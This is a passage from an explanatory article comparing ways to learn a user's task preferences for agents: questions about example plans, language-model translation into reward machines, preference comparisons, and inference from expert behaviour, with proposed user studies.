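2. The program lists all the formulas up to a certain size that agree with her labels, apart from some redundant ones, and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the list and looks for a history that satisfies only one of the two formulas. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and it drops the rival.
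4. Otherwise, the user labels that history, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with her label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
5. When it can't distinguish the hypothesis from any remaining formula, it tries larger formulas, up to a set limit, and then returns the hypothesis.

In one example, a robot should follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. One hypothesis required only that a delivery follow each pickup at some point. The program asked about a history with two pickups and then a delivery, and eliminated the hypothesis when the user rejected that history. The program can also ask questions in plain language, such as whether something is missing from a history. With one such hint, it found the right formula after 16 labels instead of 20.

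Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas. When the program compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found all 36, using ten initial labels and an average of fewer than seven more. But in these tests another program took the user's place and labelled every history correctly. A single wrong label makes the learning program delete the formula the user wants. If Claire misjudged one history in 20, she would get 16 labels right in a row only about 44% of the time, so a version for people would need a way to detect and undo mistakes.

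The method also learns only whether a plan is acceptable. To build a chain of alternatives in LPP, Claire would have to repeat the method for each alternative and then choose the levels.

### Instructions in plain language

Claire could also describe her wishes in English and let a language model formalise them. In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a language model proposes a vocabulary of events from the task descriptions, then writes a reward machine for each task. A vision model uses images of the environment to determine which events have occurred.

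The language model formalised 12 tasks ten times each. In 114 of the 120 runs, its machine was equivalent to one written by an expert, and the other six were malformed. When experts supplied the vocabulary, all 120 were correct. The instructions stated the required order explicitly, as in "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle," and for instructions this clear, people no longer need to write the formal version themselves. But if a model doesn't ask Claire what she means by her remark about the kitchen, it can produce a valid machine for the wrong reading.

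The vision model can also mislabel an image, so the program keeps a probability for each state of the machine. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of occurring at a given step. The vision model detects it 90% of the time when it occurs and reports it 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the vision model reports the event, the probability that it occurred is

(0.1 · 0.9) / (0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1) = 0.5

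If the event would earn a reward of 1, the agent receives 0.5. This calculation requires estimating the two error rates from correctly labelled examples.

Parac and Ardon trained agents on the 12 tasks. On the task of putting a cube in a drawer, their agents succeeded 87% of the time. Agents without a reward machine succeeded at most 6% of the time, including those whose vision model judged the task as a whole. On the hardest task for the vision model, which required closing and locking both a drawer and a window, the success rate was 53%, compared with 97% when the agent received correct labels. Experts wrote the vocabularies and reward machines for all these agents, so the success rates don't include errors made by the language model.

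### Comparing whole histories

People can also compare two histories and say which they prefer, and a program can fit a reward to their answers. Alinejad and colleagues trace this approach to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others. The user doesn't have to write formulas or explain her choices.

To fit a reward to comparisons, Alinejad and colleagues minimise

Σ max(0, m − [R(preferred) − R(other)])

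where R is the return of a history and m is a margin, such as 1. A pair contributes nothing once the preferred history is ahead by at least the margin.

Comparing whole histories doesn't remove the need for memory. Take Claire's wish for two different meals, which no reward on the current meal alone can express. Let d be the reward for noodles minus the reward for pizza, with no discount. If she ranks pizza then noodles above pizza twice, and noodles then pizza above noodles twice, her two answers contribute

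max(0, 1 − d) + max(0, 1 + d)

This is never less than 2, whatever d is. The program could mistake her consistent answers for careless ones.

Alinejad and colleagues avoid this problem by including the state of a finite automaton in the reward's input. They also have the automaton make the comparisons in place of a person. In one version, a history's score is

w₁ · (subgoals completed in order) − w₂ · (distance to the next subgoal)

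with w₁ much larger than w₂. In one of their games, an agent must find a key before it can open a chest. With w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 1, an agent that has the key and is eight steps from the chest scores 92, while an agent one step from the key scores −1. The program uses only the order of the scores, so their exact size doesn't matter.

They tested fitting the reward once and alternating between improving the reward and improving the agent. On four grid games and two simulated tasks (a hill-climbing car and a warehouse robot), both methods usually learned at least as efficiently as reward machines and a hand-written reward. The comparisons are easy to produce because no person is involved, but for the same reason they contain no new information about what the user wants. If the automaton allows the dinner with the uneaten pizza, the learned reward will allow it too.

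### Learning from behaviour

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer reward machines from an expert's behaviour. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different states of the machine. For example, if Claire always orders take-out after one kind of day and cooks after another, although her kitchen is in the same state, something in the day's events must matter to her. The program collects many such pairs of histories and searches for machines consistent with all of them. It also works out which places count as the same event.

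The tests used a robot on a grid of 16 cells. In one task, the robot had to go back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. From histories of up to nine steps, the program found 12 solutions, which differed only in the names of events and machine states.

There are too many long histories to check, so the program can also choose which ones to ask about. It looks for pairs on which about half of the candidate machines disagree. In a task with four rooms to patrol in order, the best version reached the correct set of machines in 96.6% of trials. It stored about 0.3 million informative pairs, compared with 414 million for the exhaustive method.

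Shehab and colleagues assume that the program can look up the probability of each of the expert's actions after any history. They also assume that the expert acts optimally for some reward machine, apart from some built-in randomness. With a real person, the program would have to estimate the action probabilities from a limited number of evenings. It could also treat a habit as a preference. If Claire orders take-out every Friday because the store closes early, the inferred machine may reward take-out on Fridays even after the store changes its hours.

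The methods also differ in where the vocabulary comes from and in what a user can do about mistakes.

| Method | Who supplies the events | How errors show | What the user can check and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about plans (Roy and Huang) | the designer, in advance | the program returns a wrong formula, or none | the formula if she can read it, otherwise more example plans |
| Instructions and images (Parac and Ardon) | a language model, from the task descriptions | the machine is malformed, or the agent misjudges its progress | the machine, and the labels one image at a time |
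| Comparisons by people | nobody | the agent behaves badly, or no reward fits the answers | the agent's behaviour, which she can correct with more comparisons |
| Comparisons by an automaton (Alinejad and colleagues) | the designer | the agent repeats any mistake in the automaton | the automaton, followed by new training |
| Expert behaviour (Shehab and colleagues) | nobody; the program groups places into unnamed events | several different machines fit, or the machine reproduces a habit | the machine, once somebody has worked out what the events are |

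### A test with users

To find out whether levels are easier to state than numbers, researchers would have to use the same formulas for everyone. They could write a menu of wishes for a household robot, carefully check the formula for each one, and ask people without training in logic to choose the wishes they share. One group would rank the alternatives for each wish, another would grade them in words from best to worst, and a third would give them numbers. Everyone would then choose between pairs of complete plans, and repeat the whole exercise a week later.

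Bienvenu and colleagues would be right to prefer grades to numbers if grades predicted people's choices equally well and either took less time to give or changed less over the week. If plain rankings did as well as grades, the grades would be unnecessary too. Asking people to choose between two plans, instead of approving one, would reduce the bias towards answering "valid" that Siu and colleagues found.

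A second experiment could compare ways of obtaining the formulas. People would state wishes in their own words, including ambiguous ones like Claire's remark about the kitchen. Some would write the formulas themselves after a short course. Others would use a language model, which would either translate their words directly or first ask them about plans on which the possible readings differ. Researchers would count how often the resulting plan went against what the person had meant. If the questions prevented most of these errors, users wouldn't have to read formulas, and designers could choose between LPP and reward machines based on what planners and learning agents handle best.
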